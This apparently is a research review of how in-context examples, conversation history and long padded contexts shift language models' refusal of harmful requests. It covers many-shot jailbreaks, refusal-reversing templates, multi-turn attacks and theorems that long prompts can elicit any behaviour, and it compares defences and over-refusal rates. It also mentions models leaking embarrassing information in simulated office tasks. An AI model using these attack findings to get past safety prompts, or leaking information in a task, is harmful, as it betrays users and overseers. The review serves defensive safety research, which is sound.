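Dai and Patel asked whether a model that sees an assistant comply learns to comply with anything, or whether it matters what the assistant complied with. They filled a conversation with up to 128 earlier turns, mixing benign examples with examples of the assistant complying with harmful requests, then added one of 1,404 harmful requests from three benchmarks. They ran each request twice, with different examples each time, and counted an answer as compliance unless a judge model classed it as a refusal. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 33.8% of the requests, Gemma-4-31B with 22.4%, OLMo-3.1-32B with 15.7% and GPT-OSS-20B with 10.3%.

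They compared three hypotheses. Under the total-count hypothesis, only the total number of examples matters, while under the harmful-count hypothesis, only the number of harmful examples matters. Under the joint-count hypothesis, the numbers of harmful and benign examples both matter, and benign examples may either raise harmful compliance ("amplification") or lower it ("dilution").

To test the total-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel kept the total number of examples fixed and changed the mix of harmful and benign ones. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo, compliance generally rose with the share of harmful examples, and the differences were statistically clear at every total from 4 to 128. In GPT-OSS, compliance barely changed with the mix. They reject the hypothesis for all four models, but for GPT-OSS the result depends on which benign examples they used.

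They then fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of benign ones, and fitted

log [P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁ · log(N_h + 1) + β₂ · log(N_b + 1),

where P is the probability of complying, N_h is the number of harmful examples and N_b the number of benign ones. If β₂ is zero, benign examples make no difference. The last column of the table uses the formula, with natural logarithms, to show what adding 31 benign examples would do to a compliance rate of 50%.

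| Model | β₂ | Dai and Patel's reading | 50% compliance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | Dilution | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | Dilution | 35% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | Only harmful examples count | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | Slight amplification | 53% |

In Llama and Gemma, then, adding benign examples made the prompt longer but harmful answers rarer, which is hard to explain by length alone. The benign examples must have strengthened refusal themselves, because with 16 harmful and 48 benign examples, Llama complied with between 16% and 20% of requests in three of the orders tested, well below its 33.8% with no examples. If the benign examples had only drawn attention away from the harmful ones, as the attention account might suggest, compliance could not have fallen below 33.8%.

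This favours the Bayesian account, in which a series of ordinary helpful answers is evidence that the assistant is ordinary and well-behaved. The trends were also similar when the benign examples were harmless rewrites of the harmful requests, cut to roughly the same length, so neither topic nor length explains them. However, *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that safety lapses in older open models depended more on the prompt's length than on its content, so length may still matter in some settings.

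### The same examples at different stages of training

Dai and Patel tested versions of OLMo that its developers had published from several stages of post-training, to see when the effect of benign examples changes. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, enough for 31 benign examples to raise a compliance rate of 50% to 58%. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable. After this stage, β₂ was indistinguishable from zero (−0.011), and it remained so through the final stage, reinforcement learning.

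So the same examples can weaken refusal in one version of a model but not in the next. Formulas based on length or the number of examples don't predict this. The Bayesian account can accommodate it, because training may change what a helpful answer is evidence of. The account based on internal directions can too, because training may change what the examples act on, so the result doesn't help us choose between them. The evidence also comes from a single series of models, and the new stage brought new training data as well as a new method.

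### The examples nearest the request

Order also had a large effect. Dai and Patel arranged 32 benign and 32 harmful examples in five ways. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last, just before the new request. The gap between that order and the one with harmful examples first was about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Compliance in GPT-OSS varied by only one or two points.

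Harmful examples had about the same effect at the beginning as in the middle, which suggests that their effect depended on whether any were close to the request. This was clearest in Gemma when harmful examples were scarce. With 16 harmful and 48 benign examples, it complied with 51.1% of requests when the harmful ones came last and between 22% and 32% otherwise. When 48 of the 64 examples were harmful, alternating harmful and benign ones led to slightly more compliance (72.5%) than putting the harmful ones last (68.3%), presumably because some harmful examples were near the end either way.

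To fit this, the Bayesian account needs the extra assumption that recent evidence counts for more, and the internal-direction account needs the assumption that attention gives later examples more weight. These assumptions aren't strange, but they don't follow from the accounts themselves.

In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) reports that position makes no difference, at least when models give yes-or-no verdicts. Temkit gave GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B a conversation with 50 turns of earlier verdicts, then asked them whether pieces of code were ready for use. Five of the turns were skewed towards "no" and the other 45 were balanced. The share of "no" answers shifted by 36 points when the skewed turns came first, 39 when they came last and 38 when they were spread out.

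However, 50 balanced turns with no skew shifted the same two models by 30 and 45 points, an average of about 38. The five skewed turns therefore seem to have added nothing wherever they stood, so the experiment can't show whether their position mattered. In another comparison in the same paper, Temkit filled the 50 turns with factual questions, such as the capital of France, and the shifts were only 5 and 18 points. The content of the turns evidently mattered much more than their number.

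*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) offers some evidence on how a preference for recent examples could arise. The study examined three base models with three to four billion parameters as they learned to label sentences with invented words. Attention heads in the upper layers copied the labels of matching examples and favoured the latest ones. About two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, counteracted the most recent label. Disabling the brakes left the model biased towards whichever label it had just seen. A different balance between the two groups of heads might explain why Gemma is so sensitive to order and GPT-OSS is not, but nobody has looked for these heads in a model deciding whether to refuse.

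If the recency effect applies to refusal examples, the last few should have the most influence, whether they help or harm. A researcher could test this in Qwen3-30B by placing five ordinary tasks after the twenty refusals, which should recover part of the lost safety on AgentHarm. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' tests, a single refusal placed after the request had a large advantage. This fits the same pattern, but the advantage could also come from the refusal following the request it was meant to affect.

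### Copying the form but not the decision

To distinguish copying the examples' wording from complying with the request, Dai and Patel began every example response with a fixed phrase, either "Answer:" or "Sure I can help with that!". They then counted separately how often the model copied the phrase and how often it complied.

Llama copied the examples' format even when it refused. When the examples began with "Answer:", so did 86.9% of its refusals, and when they began with the offer to help, 51.5% did. Gemma used the offer in 52.1% of its compliant answers but only 0.1% of its refusals. OLMo also copied the format when refusing, but less often than Llama, and GPT-OSS almost always used its standard refusal. Dai and Patel conclude that refusing overrides any format Gemma learned from the examples, whereas in Llama the format and the decision whether to refuse are determined separately.

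Llama can start a response by offering to help and still refuse. This supports part of the form explanation, because the model clearly can pick up wording without the behaviour that went with it. But it also undermines a stronger version, in which copying the opening words makes the model copy the rest of the behaviour too.

Adding the offer of help to the examples raised harmful compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo and lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that Gemma may treat the phrase as suspicious, or that the phrase may clash with how Gemma normally writes when it complies. The second explanation gives some indirect support to the idea that unfamiliar wording caused Qwen3-30B's collapse, though Gemma's examples showed compliance rather than refusal.

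### Twenty ordinary tasks before a harmful one

Sun and colleagues used no refusal examples in their main experiment. They had each agent complete up to twenty ordinary tasks, such as checking a balance or reading an email, as what they call a warm-up, and then gave it one of SODA's 400 harmful tasks. All seven models were safer after twenty warm-up tasks than after none, by 9 percentage points (Gemma4-26B, from 82.9% to 91.8%) to 52 (Llama-3.1-8B, from 5.7% to 57.8%).

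The speed of the change varied by model. After one task, Llama-3.1-8B had reached 38.8% and made nearly two-thirds of its eventual gain. Qwen3-4B rose only from 44.1% to 45.6% after one task, but reached 57.6% after five and 72.5% after twenty.

The warm-up also provides the most direct evidence against crowding out. Sun and colleagues repeated the test with a system prompt that told the agent to put user safety first and refuse harmful requests. If crowding out were the main effect, twenty completed tasks should have weakened that instruction, because they are far longer than it is. Instead, safety rose in six models, for example from 60.6% to 87.9% in Llama-3.3-70B, and stayed level in Qwen3.5-9B. If the instruction did lose attention, something else in the added text more than made up for it.

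### Requests or replies

Sun and colleagues then replaced parts of the warm-up to find out which ones produced the gain. The table shows how safety on SODA changed from zero to twenty earlier turns, averaged over the seven models, with the lowest and highest results for individual models.

| Earlier requests | Earlier replies | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | The agent's own | +25 | +9 to +52 |
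| Ordinary tasks | Short agreeable sentence | +34 | +7 to +85 |
| Ordinary tasks | Random text | +37 | +11 to +86 |
| Ordinary tasks | Blank | +24 | +6 to +51 |
| Random text | The agent's own | +16 | +2 to +55 |
| Blank | The agent's own | +15 | 0 to +37 |
| Random text | Random text | +15 | −6 to +65 |
| Blank | Blank | +7 | −10 to +33 |

Blank turns alone raised safety by 7 points on average. Adding the requests brought the gain to 24 points, and adding only the replies brought it to 15, so the requests contributed about twice as much as the replies.

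Blanking the replies hardly changed the average gain. If only length mattered, blanking them should have removed much of the gain, because a completed task can include several tool calls and their results. Extra turns don't improve safety by themselves, since twenty blank exchanges lowered it by 8 points in Qwen3-4B and 10 in Qwen3-30B.

Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary tasks activate an "agent persona" that is more cautious than the model is at the start of a conversation. This is a form of the Bayesian account in which the requests are evidence about the model's role. Wei and colleagues' theorem assumes that only the replies provide such evidence. Their suggestion contradicts that assumption and makes it more plausible that harmful requests could weaken refusal even when every reply is a refusal.

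Some models don't follow the average pattern, though. Qwen3.5-9B gained 24 points from random text on both sides, more than it gained from real tasks. It gained only 6 points from real tasks with blank replies. Llama-3.1-8B also gained more from random text on both sides (65 points) than from real tasks (52). Random text isn't evidence of a working agent, so an inferred role can't fully explain the gains in these two models.

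The versions with short agreeable or random replies also make the replies look less important than they are. After twenty replies such as "Sure, I can help", with no tool call, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use, fell from 78.9% to 50.4%. After twenty real tasks, it rose from 79.6% to 87.3%. Part of the extra safety from agreeable replies may therefore come from the agent learning to answer in a sentence and do nothing, as the form explanation predicts. It is better to compare real replies with blank ones, because blank replies damaged tool use less.

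As evidence for the internal-direction account, Sun and colleagues recorded each model's activations as it began its answer and projected them onto a two-dimensional map. A straight line separated safe from unsafe outcomes with over 90% accuracy in the models shown, and the activations for harmful requests moved across it as the number of completed tasks grew. The change is therefore visible inside the network, but this doesn't show that the movement causes the safer behaviour. The researchers used the outcomes to draw the line, so activations should cross it as more outcomes become safe.

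Other work suggests that requests also carry much of the useful information in ordinary conversations. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced all of a model's earlier replies with a placeholder and kept the user's messages. They didn't measure safety, but judged quality fell only modestly, and answers stayed on topic about as often. Removing a reply sometimes helped, for example by keeping a model from copying an unsuitable setting from its earlier code.

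In the classification tasks that Gao and Gao studied, the model compared the new sentence with the example sentences to choose which examples to use, then copied their labels. In one test, replacing an example sentence with another of the same class changed the odds of the right label by about 8%, while replacing it with one of the other class changed them by a factor of about 18. If refusal worked this way, the model would match a harmful request to the harmful requests in the prompt and copy their refusals. That could explain the safety gains on SODA, but not a collapse on AgentHarm.

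### After a single refusal

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) contains the closest comparison of a refused request with an answered one. Jordan asked nine commercial models 60 questions that call for a critical opinion, such as which institution of a certain kind best fits an allegation. Some conversations began with a neutral factual question on the same topic, which the model answered. Others began with an exaggerated demand based on either the same question or an unrelated one, which the model usually refused.

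One answered factual question made all nine models less likely to give the opinion, by 17.8 points on average. This resembles the warm-up effect, but it took only a single turn and occurred in much larger models. An unrelated refusal lowered compliance significantly in five models, by 12 to 31 points, but it made another refusal less likely in Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.5, raising compliance by 16.8 and 10.7 points. Unfamiliar wording can't explain this, because the models had written the refusals themselves.

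The request mattered as well as the refusal. Jordan used the same exaggerated demands in the related and unrelated conditions and changed only the question that followed. Compliance was higher after the related demand in all nine models, by up to 22.8 points. If only the number of refusals or the length of the text mattered, compliance would have been the same in both conditions.

These questions ask for opinions, though, not help with anything dangerous. Jordan also used requests that the models had sometimes refused on public benchmarks. Most of these requests were for usable material such as instructions or code. With them, a related refusal did not significantly increase compliance, and Opus 5's compliance rate fell by 13.3 points. As Jordan acknowledges, the design also lacks a condition in which the model answers an unrelated question. Without it, we can't tell how much of the effect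 of an unrelated refusal comes from the refusal and how much from the change of subject.

### The comparison nobody has made

Neither Dai and Patel's mixtures nor the warm-up ablation varied refusal examples. Sun and colleagues tested refusal examples separately, but each one paired a harmful request with a scripted apology, so either the requests or the apologies could have caused the collapse in Qwen3-30B. Separating the two effects would require pairing the same harmful requests with three kinds of reply: a refusal, a neutral sentence and a blank.

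The versions would have to be equally long. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to match the length of the original. On the same 264 conversations about ordinary tasks, the two versions raised scores by 0.069 and 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a refusal experiment, the neutral replies could be matched to the length of the refusals in the same way, and filler before the first turn could make up the missing length in the version with blank replies.

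Suppose the system prompt contains a safety instruction. The explanations then predict different results.

| Explanation | Harmful requests with refusals | With neutral replies | With blank replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests are evidence of a red-team transcript | Safety may fall | Falls further | Falls further |
| Refusals push the internal state towards refusing | Rises | Little change | Little change |
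| The model copies the form of the replies | Rises, with more over-refusal | More empty acknowledgements | Little change |
| Added text crowds out the instruction | Falls | Falls equally | Falls equally |

If safety fell only with the refusals, none of these predictions would hold, and the scripted wording would become the main suspect.

"Acknowledged" is not a perfectly neutral reply to a harmful request, because it might look like agreement. Giving the same reply to ordinary requests would show how much effect the word has by itself. It would also help to run every version twice, once with the examples as earlier turns and once with them at the end of the system prompt, one of the four positions that Cobbina and Zhou compared on other tasks. Qwen3-30B is the obvious model to start with. One run on AgentHarm would be enough to trace a fall as large as that model's, but not to rank versions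 that differ by five or ten points.

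## What this implies for prompt-based alignment in long contexts

A safety prompt usually sits at the start of the context, and a harmful request may arrive tens of thousands of tokens later. In most tests of refusal examples, the examples came just before the request, so the results may not apply to long conversations.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a prompt opens with a safety instruction and a few refusal examples, followed by a long stretch of neutral text and then a harmful request. On the Bayesian account, an assistant that refuses and one that doesn't are about equally likely to produce the neutral text, so it shouldn't change what the model has inferred. The safety prompt should keep its effect however long the neutral text is, unless the model gives older evidence less weight, as the recency results suggest.

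If examples work by shifting the model's internal state, and that shift relies on attention to the safety prompt, it should weaken as other text competes for that attention. This weakening should not occur if researchers instead add the shift directly to every token's activation.

The form explanation predicts that refusal examples will lose influence as the model picks up the style of more recent text, but it doesn't cover plain instructions. Crowding out predicts that a plain instruction's influence will decline steeply, because an instruction of about 85 tokens makes up only 0.1% of the text once 65,000 tokens follow it. Safety should then fall to, but not below, the level it would have without the instruction.

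### A book between the instruction and the request

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, ran the closest test of these predictions. They gave Qwen3.5-4B a safety instruction, then up to 65,536 tokens of the 1908 book *The Horse in History*, then a jailbreak. The jailbreak came from two fixed templates that tell the model to treat its own refusal as something to reverse.

Without the book, the model resisted 44% of these attacks. A short safety instruction raised that to about 65%, and a 7,700-token abridgement of Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, raised it to about 87%. The benefit of prompting shrank as Lowet and Kurzeja added more of the book, and eventually the prompted model did worse than the unprompted model given the same amount of the book.

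The book also changed how often the unprompted model resisted attacks, from 44.8% with no added text to 52.5% with 8,192 tokens, 50.6% with 16,384, 45.9% with 32,768 and 35.9% with 65,536. The test pool had 259 harmful goals, which implies a standard error of up to three points, so the early rise could be partly chance. Any test of a safety prompt in a long context needs an unprompted comparison at the same length.

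| Explanation | Prediction when neutral text follows a safety prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Examples are evidence | The benefit lasts, or fades if older evidence counts for less | It faded, then reversed |
| Examples push the internal state | The benefit fades if it depends on attention, but lasts if researchers add the push at every token | Both happened |
| Examples teach a form | Examples lose influence; no prediction for an instruction | Untested, because the prompts were instructions |
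| Added text crowds out the instruction | The benefit shrinks to zero and stops there | It shrank, then fell below zero |

None of the explanations predicts the reversal. The wording may have caused it, since the short instruction also tells the model to help fully and "without hedging" when a request is legitimate. If that half of the instruction kept its effect longer than the half about refusing, the prompt would make the model more compliant. Lowet and Kurzeja didn't test this, but a developer could check by deleting the sentence about helping fully.

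The evidence is narrow in other ways too. Lowet and Kurzeja used only one kind of jailbreak for the padding test, because the success of the others varied a lot with length even when the model had no defence. Qwen3.5-4B is also an unusual transformer, since only a quarter of its attention layers are standard and the rest compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary. A distant instruction may lose influence differently in a model with standard attention throughout.

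### Defences that act at every token

Lowet and Kurzeja compared the prompts with defences that change the model's computation at every token. The simplest was steering along the refusal direction. They also built "constitutional adapters". Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents showing an AI behaving in line with the constitution, and a similar set based on a handbook about careful work that had no ethical content. Lowet and Kurzeja trained a small add-on on each set and subtracted the second add-on from the first, which removed the style changes both sets had caused.

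The add-on was either a low-rank adapter, which makes a small change to the model's weights, or a steering vector whose strength varies with the activation at each token. Neither was trained on harmful requests or jailbreaks. Both stayed effective as the book text grew longer, but so did ordinary refusal steering, so the durability probably comes from acting at every token and not from the constitutional training. The design nearly guarantees this durability, which makes it weak evidence for the internal-direction account of how examples work.

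The table shows averages of Lowet and Kurzeja's results for Qwen3.5-4B without padding. The fixed jailbreaks are four kinds of single-message attack, and the conversational attacks are two methods that build up to the harmful request over many turns.

| Defence | Success of fixed jailbreaks | Success of conversational attacks | Safe XSTest questions refused | Coding tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
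| None | 35% | 97% | 5% | 46% |
| Short safety prompt | 13% | 93% | 10% | 44% |
| Constitution prompt | 12% | 95% | 13% | 45% |
| Refusal steering | 11% | 90% | 15% | 44% |
| Constitutional adapter, weights | 4% | 67% | 24% | 25% |
| Constitutional adapter, steering | 11% | 67% | 26% | 38% |

A short prompt did nearly as well as refusal steering against single messages and caused less over-refusal. Both prompts were almost useless against attacks spread over a conversation. The adapters did much better against these attacks, but two-thirds still succeeded, and the weight-based adapter cut the model's coding score by nearly half. The adapters' effects also varied between training runs. Across three runs of the weight-based version, refusals of safe XSTest questions rose by 7, 16 and 35 points. The benefits were generally smaller and less consistent in three other model families.

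### Long tasks and long documents

Long contexts can change refusal behavior even without a safety prompt. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models AgentHarm tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. They used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that any failures would be due to the padding rather than the task's difficulty.

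With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens, but it was lower in a further run with 800,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate started near 80% and fell at 200,000 tokens, to about 10% according to the paper's abstract or to about half its starting level according to the main text. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout, and DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed little until the model neared the limit of its context window.

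These shifts in refusal rates don't correspond directly to changes in safety. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero, so by 200,000 tokens Grok was refusing less but could no longer do the harmless tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals. They also found that a few refusals came only after the agent had used a tool, though these count as successes in a simple refusal rate.

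Padding hurt performance less when it came before the task than when it came after. This agrees with the recency results and is mildly reassuring, since a long conversation history normally comes before the newest request. But a safety prompt at the start of the conversation is at a disadvantage, because the whole history lies between it and the answer.

The topic of the added text also matters. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,543 harmful instructions with related documents averaging 5,424 words and tested 16 models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Haiku's safety rate fell from 89.9% without the document to 77.7% with it, GPT-4o's from 73.7% to 40.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 74.2% to 13.4%.

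The scoring exaggerates these losses. Lu and colleagues put each instruction both before and after its document and counted a case as safe only if both answers were safe, while the version without a document needed only one safe answer. If Llama's two answers were independent and each had a 74.2% chance of being safe, both would be safe 55% of the time. Requiring two safe answers could therefore explain at most 19 of the 61 points lost.

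On a sample of 400 cases, related documents lowered safety more than unrelated documents or random words of the same length, so length isn't the whole cause. A related document may make a harmful answer easier to write, because the model can summarise or rework its text. It may also be evidence that the conversation is about harmful things. GPT-4o lost most of its safety with the first 500 words and changed little after that, while the Llama models kept getting less safe as the documents grew. Kim and colleagues found that even meaningless filler could weaken refusal, so how much content and length each matter seems to depend on the model.

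### A theorem about protective prompts

Books and documents are not chosen to defeat a safety prompt, but an attacker's text is. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can draw out any behaviour that a model has a non-zero probability of showing. Like Wei and colleagues' theorem on refusal examples, theirs treats the model as a mixture of two parts:

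P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊.

P₋ is the badly behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part, and α is the starting weight of P₋. Each sentence has a behaviour score B from −1 to +1, and the average score of P₋ is at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. The two parts must also stay distinguishable, meaning that the log-probability of a sentence sampled from P₋ must, on average, be more than β higher under P₋ than under P₊.

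An attacker who fills the prompt with sentences typical of P₋ then multiplies the odds of that part by roughly e^β per sentence. Even a tiny α grows quickly at that rate. Theorem 1 gives a number of sentences that is enough to bring the model's average score below γ + ε:

(1/β) · (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4).

For two behaviours in Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that ln 1/α lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If ln 1/α is 18, the bad part starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula then gives (18 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5 = 4.3, so five sentences are enough.

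Theorem 2 adds a protective prompt of L sentences. The attacker's prompt then needs to be longer by about

(β′/β) · L + (σ/β) · √(L/δ) + 1,

where β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence in a sentence, σ measures how much that evidence varies, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues measured β′/β = 1.5 and σ/β = 0.35. With δ = 0.1, ten protective sentences add 15 + 3.5 + 1 = 19.5 sentences to the attack. A protective prompt can delay a determined attacker, but no finite prompt can stop one who has unlimited space.

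Both formulas give lengths that are enough for an attack, but a shorter attack may also work, so the theorem doesn't show that doubling a protective prompt doubles the protection. In Wolf and colleagues' test on Llama 2 13B chat, the model's default safety prompt delayed the bad behaviour by only about one sentence.

The theorem does not predict that refusal examples will backfire. It assumes that the protective text is typical of P₊, so the attack length in its guarantee increases with the length of the protective prompt. The harmful request in a refusal example may break that assumption. The theorem does not cover neutral text, because such text is about equally probable under both parts.

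In a conversation, the model's own good replies also count as protective text. On this view, each refusal the model writes works like a refusal example in the developer's prompt. A third theorem shows that an attacker can still succeed, but needs enough text to outweigh these replies.

### Replies to the theorem

The simplest response is to limit prompt length. Wolf and colleagues accept that this could work in theory, because a smaller α requires a longer attack. But a five-sentence attack fits in any useful context window, and α would have to be far smaller before attacks became too long to fit.

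Wolf and colleagues answered another objection, that an attacker has no access to P₋ and so can't write text typical of it. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and used its sentences instead, which worked about as quickly as the theory predicted. But the copy is only a stand-in for P₋, and the attack's success doesn't show that the original model contains two separate parts.

The theorem also measures behaviour one sentence at a time. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, object to treating models as writers of single sentences and analyse longer answers. They split a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous device, and a query, the way of asking about it. The attacker can change only the query. They still conclude that alignment can't rule out jailbreaks. Their proof assumes that safety training leaves harmful answers possible, much as Wolf and colleagues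 assume that α is above zero, so the two results aren't fully independent.

Su and colleagues conclude that training should change. Standard reinforcement learning penalises a model for moving away from its original response to a request, even when the request is harmful and the original response was bad. Their version penalises the model for moving away from the response the original model would give to a safer form of the request. The resulting models resisted attacks better on two benchmarks without losing quality on MT-Bench.

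The most direct way around the theorem is to stop relying on the prompt. Wolf and colleagues' results cover models with fixed weights, whose behaviour only text can change. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) shows that, under the conditions of its framework, steering can guarantee alignment. Alignment improves in proportion to the strength of the steering, while helpfulness falls with the square of it. If a strength of r added 10r points of alignment and removed r² points of helpfulness, a strength of 2 would add 20 points of alignment and remove 4 of helpfulness, while a strength of 8 would add 80 and remove 64. Mild steering therefore loses less helpfulness for each point of alignment gained.

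*The Defense Trilemma* (2026), a later impossibility result about defences that process a model's input, likewise does not cover training, architectural changes or human oversight. All of these theorems also concern adversaries. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) argues that system prompts and fine-tuning work fairly well in ordinary use and are too brittle only against people who set out to defeat them. A developer whose users are mostly honest can still benefit from a safety prompt that a skilled attacker could beat.

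### Comparing the remedies

The evidence for the available remedies comes from different models, attacks and judges, so the sizes in the table can't rank them.

| Remedy | Evidence in its favour | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| One to four refusal examples | Two examples cut attack success on Vicuna from 60% to 4% (Wei and colleagues) | Three examples lowered safety beside a task-style prompt |
| Twenty refusal examples | AgentHarm safety rose by 15 points on average (Sun and colleagues) | One model lost 41 points; over-refusal rose by up to 15 points |
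| Twenty ordinary tasks | AgentHarm safety rose by 23 points on average (Sun and colleagues) | They take up much more space |
| Reasons in place of stock refusals | False refusals on XSTest fell from 48% to 19% in Llama-3.1-8B (Kim and Kim) | Slightly more harmful answers; tested on base models |
| A refusal example after the request | Many-shot attack success on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 63.5% to 4.2% (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) | Untested with long neutral text |
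| A written warning before and after | Many-shot attack success fell from 61% to 2% (Anil and colleagues) | One model from 2023 |
| Training against long attacks | Appropriate responses rose from 56% to 98% (Ackerman and Panickssery) | Requires access to the weights |
| Steering or adapters | Still effective after 65,536 tokens (Lowet and Kurzeja) | More over-refusal; adapters also hurt coding |

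For a developer who can only edit the prompt, moving the safety text closer to the request looks like the best first step. It is easy to do, and both the recency results and the padding results support it. A reminder after the latest message stays close to the request even in a long conversation. Because text in a user's turn carries less authority than system text, the developer should keep the original instruction and add only a short reminder.

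The case for using many refusal examples is weak, since the first few bring most of the benefit. Mixing benign examples with the refusals is promising, especially harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. But the evidence for this is indirect, because researchers have mostly tested benign examples alone or alongside examples of harmful compliance.

The benefit of giving reasons is clearer in examples than in instructions. Lowet and Kurzeja's constitution prompt explains its values at length, but it did only about as well as the short safety prompt against the fixed jailbreaks. It did better on the templates that reverse refusals and worse on requests reworded in the past tense, where attacks succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 12% for the short prompt. The constitution prompt was more useful when nobody asked for anything harmful. In simulated office tasks that gave the model a motive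 to leak embarrassing information, it cut the share of runs with a leak from 39% to 21%, while the share with the short prompt was 41%. Lowet and Kurzeja also tried twenty wordings of each prompt and saw no large differences in jailbreak defence or over-refusal, so an instruction's wording may matter less than its position.

A developer who controls the weights or the inference process has stronger options. Training removes the problem of distance, and steering lets a service strengthen the defence in a suspicious session without ending it. Both take more work than editing a prompt, and both still require checks for over-refusal.

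### What to measure before adding examples

A developer should test several numbers of examples, such as 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The version with no examples must still include the safety instruction. Otherwise the instruction's benefit can hide the harm the examples do.

The test should include kinds of harmful requests that the examples don't cover, since a test on SODA alone would have missed Qwen3-30B's collapse. The legitimate requests should use the same tools or the same alarming words as the harmful ones.

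The test should also include long contexts, and padding of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens between the safety prompt and the request would cover the range in which Lowet and Kurzeja saw prompting fail. Some of the padding should be neutral and some related to the request, since the two can have different effects. At each length, the developer should also run the model without the safety prompt. They should record whether the model can still do harmless tasks, because a model that has stopped working will look safe. For agents, they should also record which tools the model used before it refused.

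Such a test needs a large sample to detect small differences. At a safety rate near 80%, a difference of five points equals two standard errors only with about 500 requests in each condition. Testing six example counts at four context lengths would then take 12,000 runs. Comparing all six in a short context, then testing only the best two and the version without examples at the longer lengths, would take fewer runs but could miss a count that works well only in long contexts.

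The developer should repeat the test whenever the model changes, because further training can change what the same examples do, as it did in OLMo.
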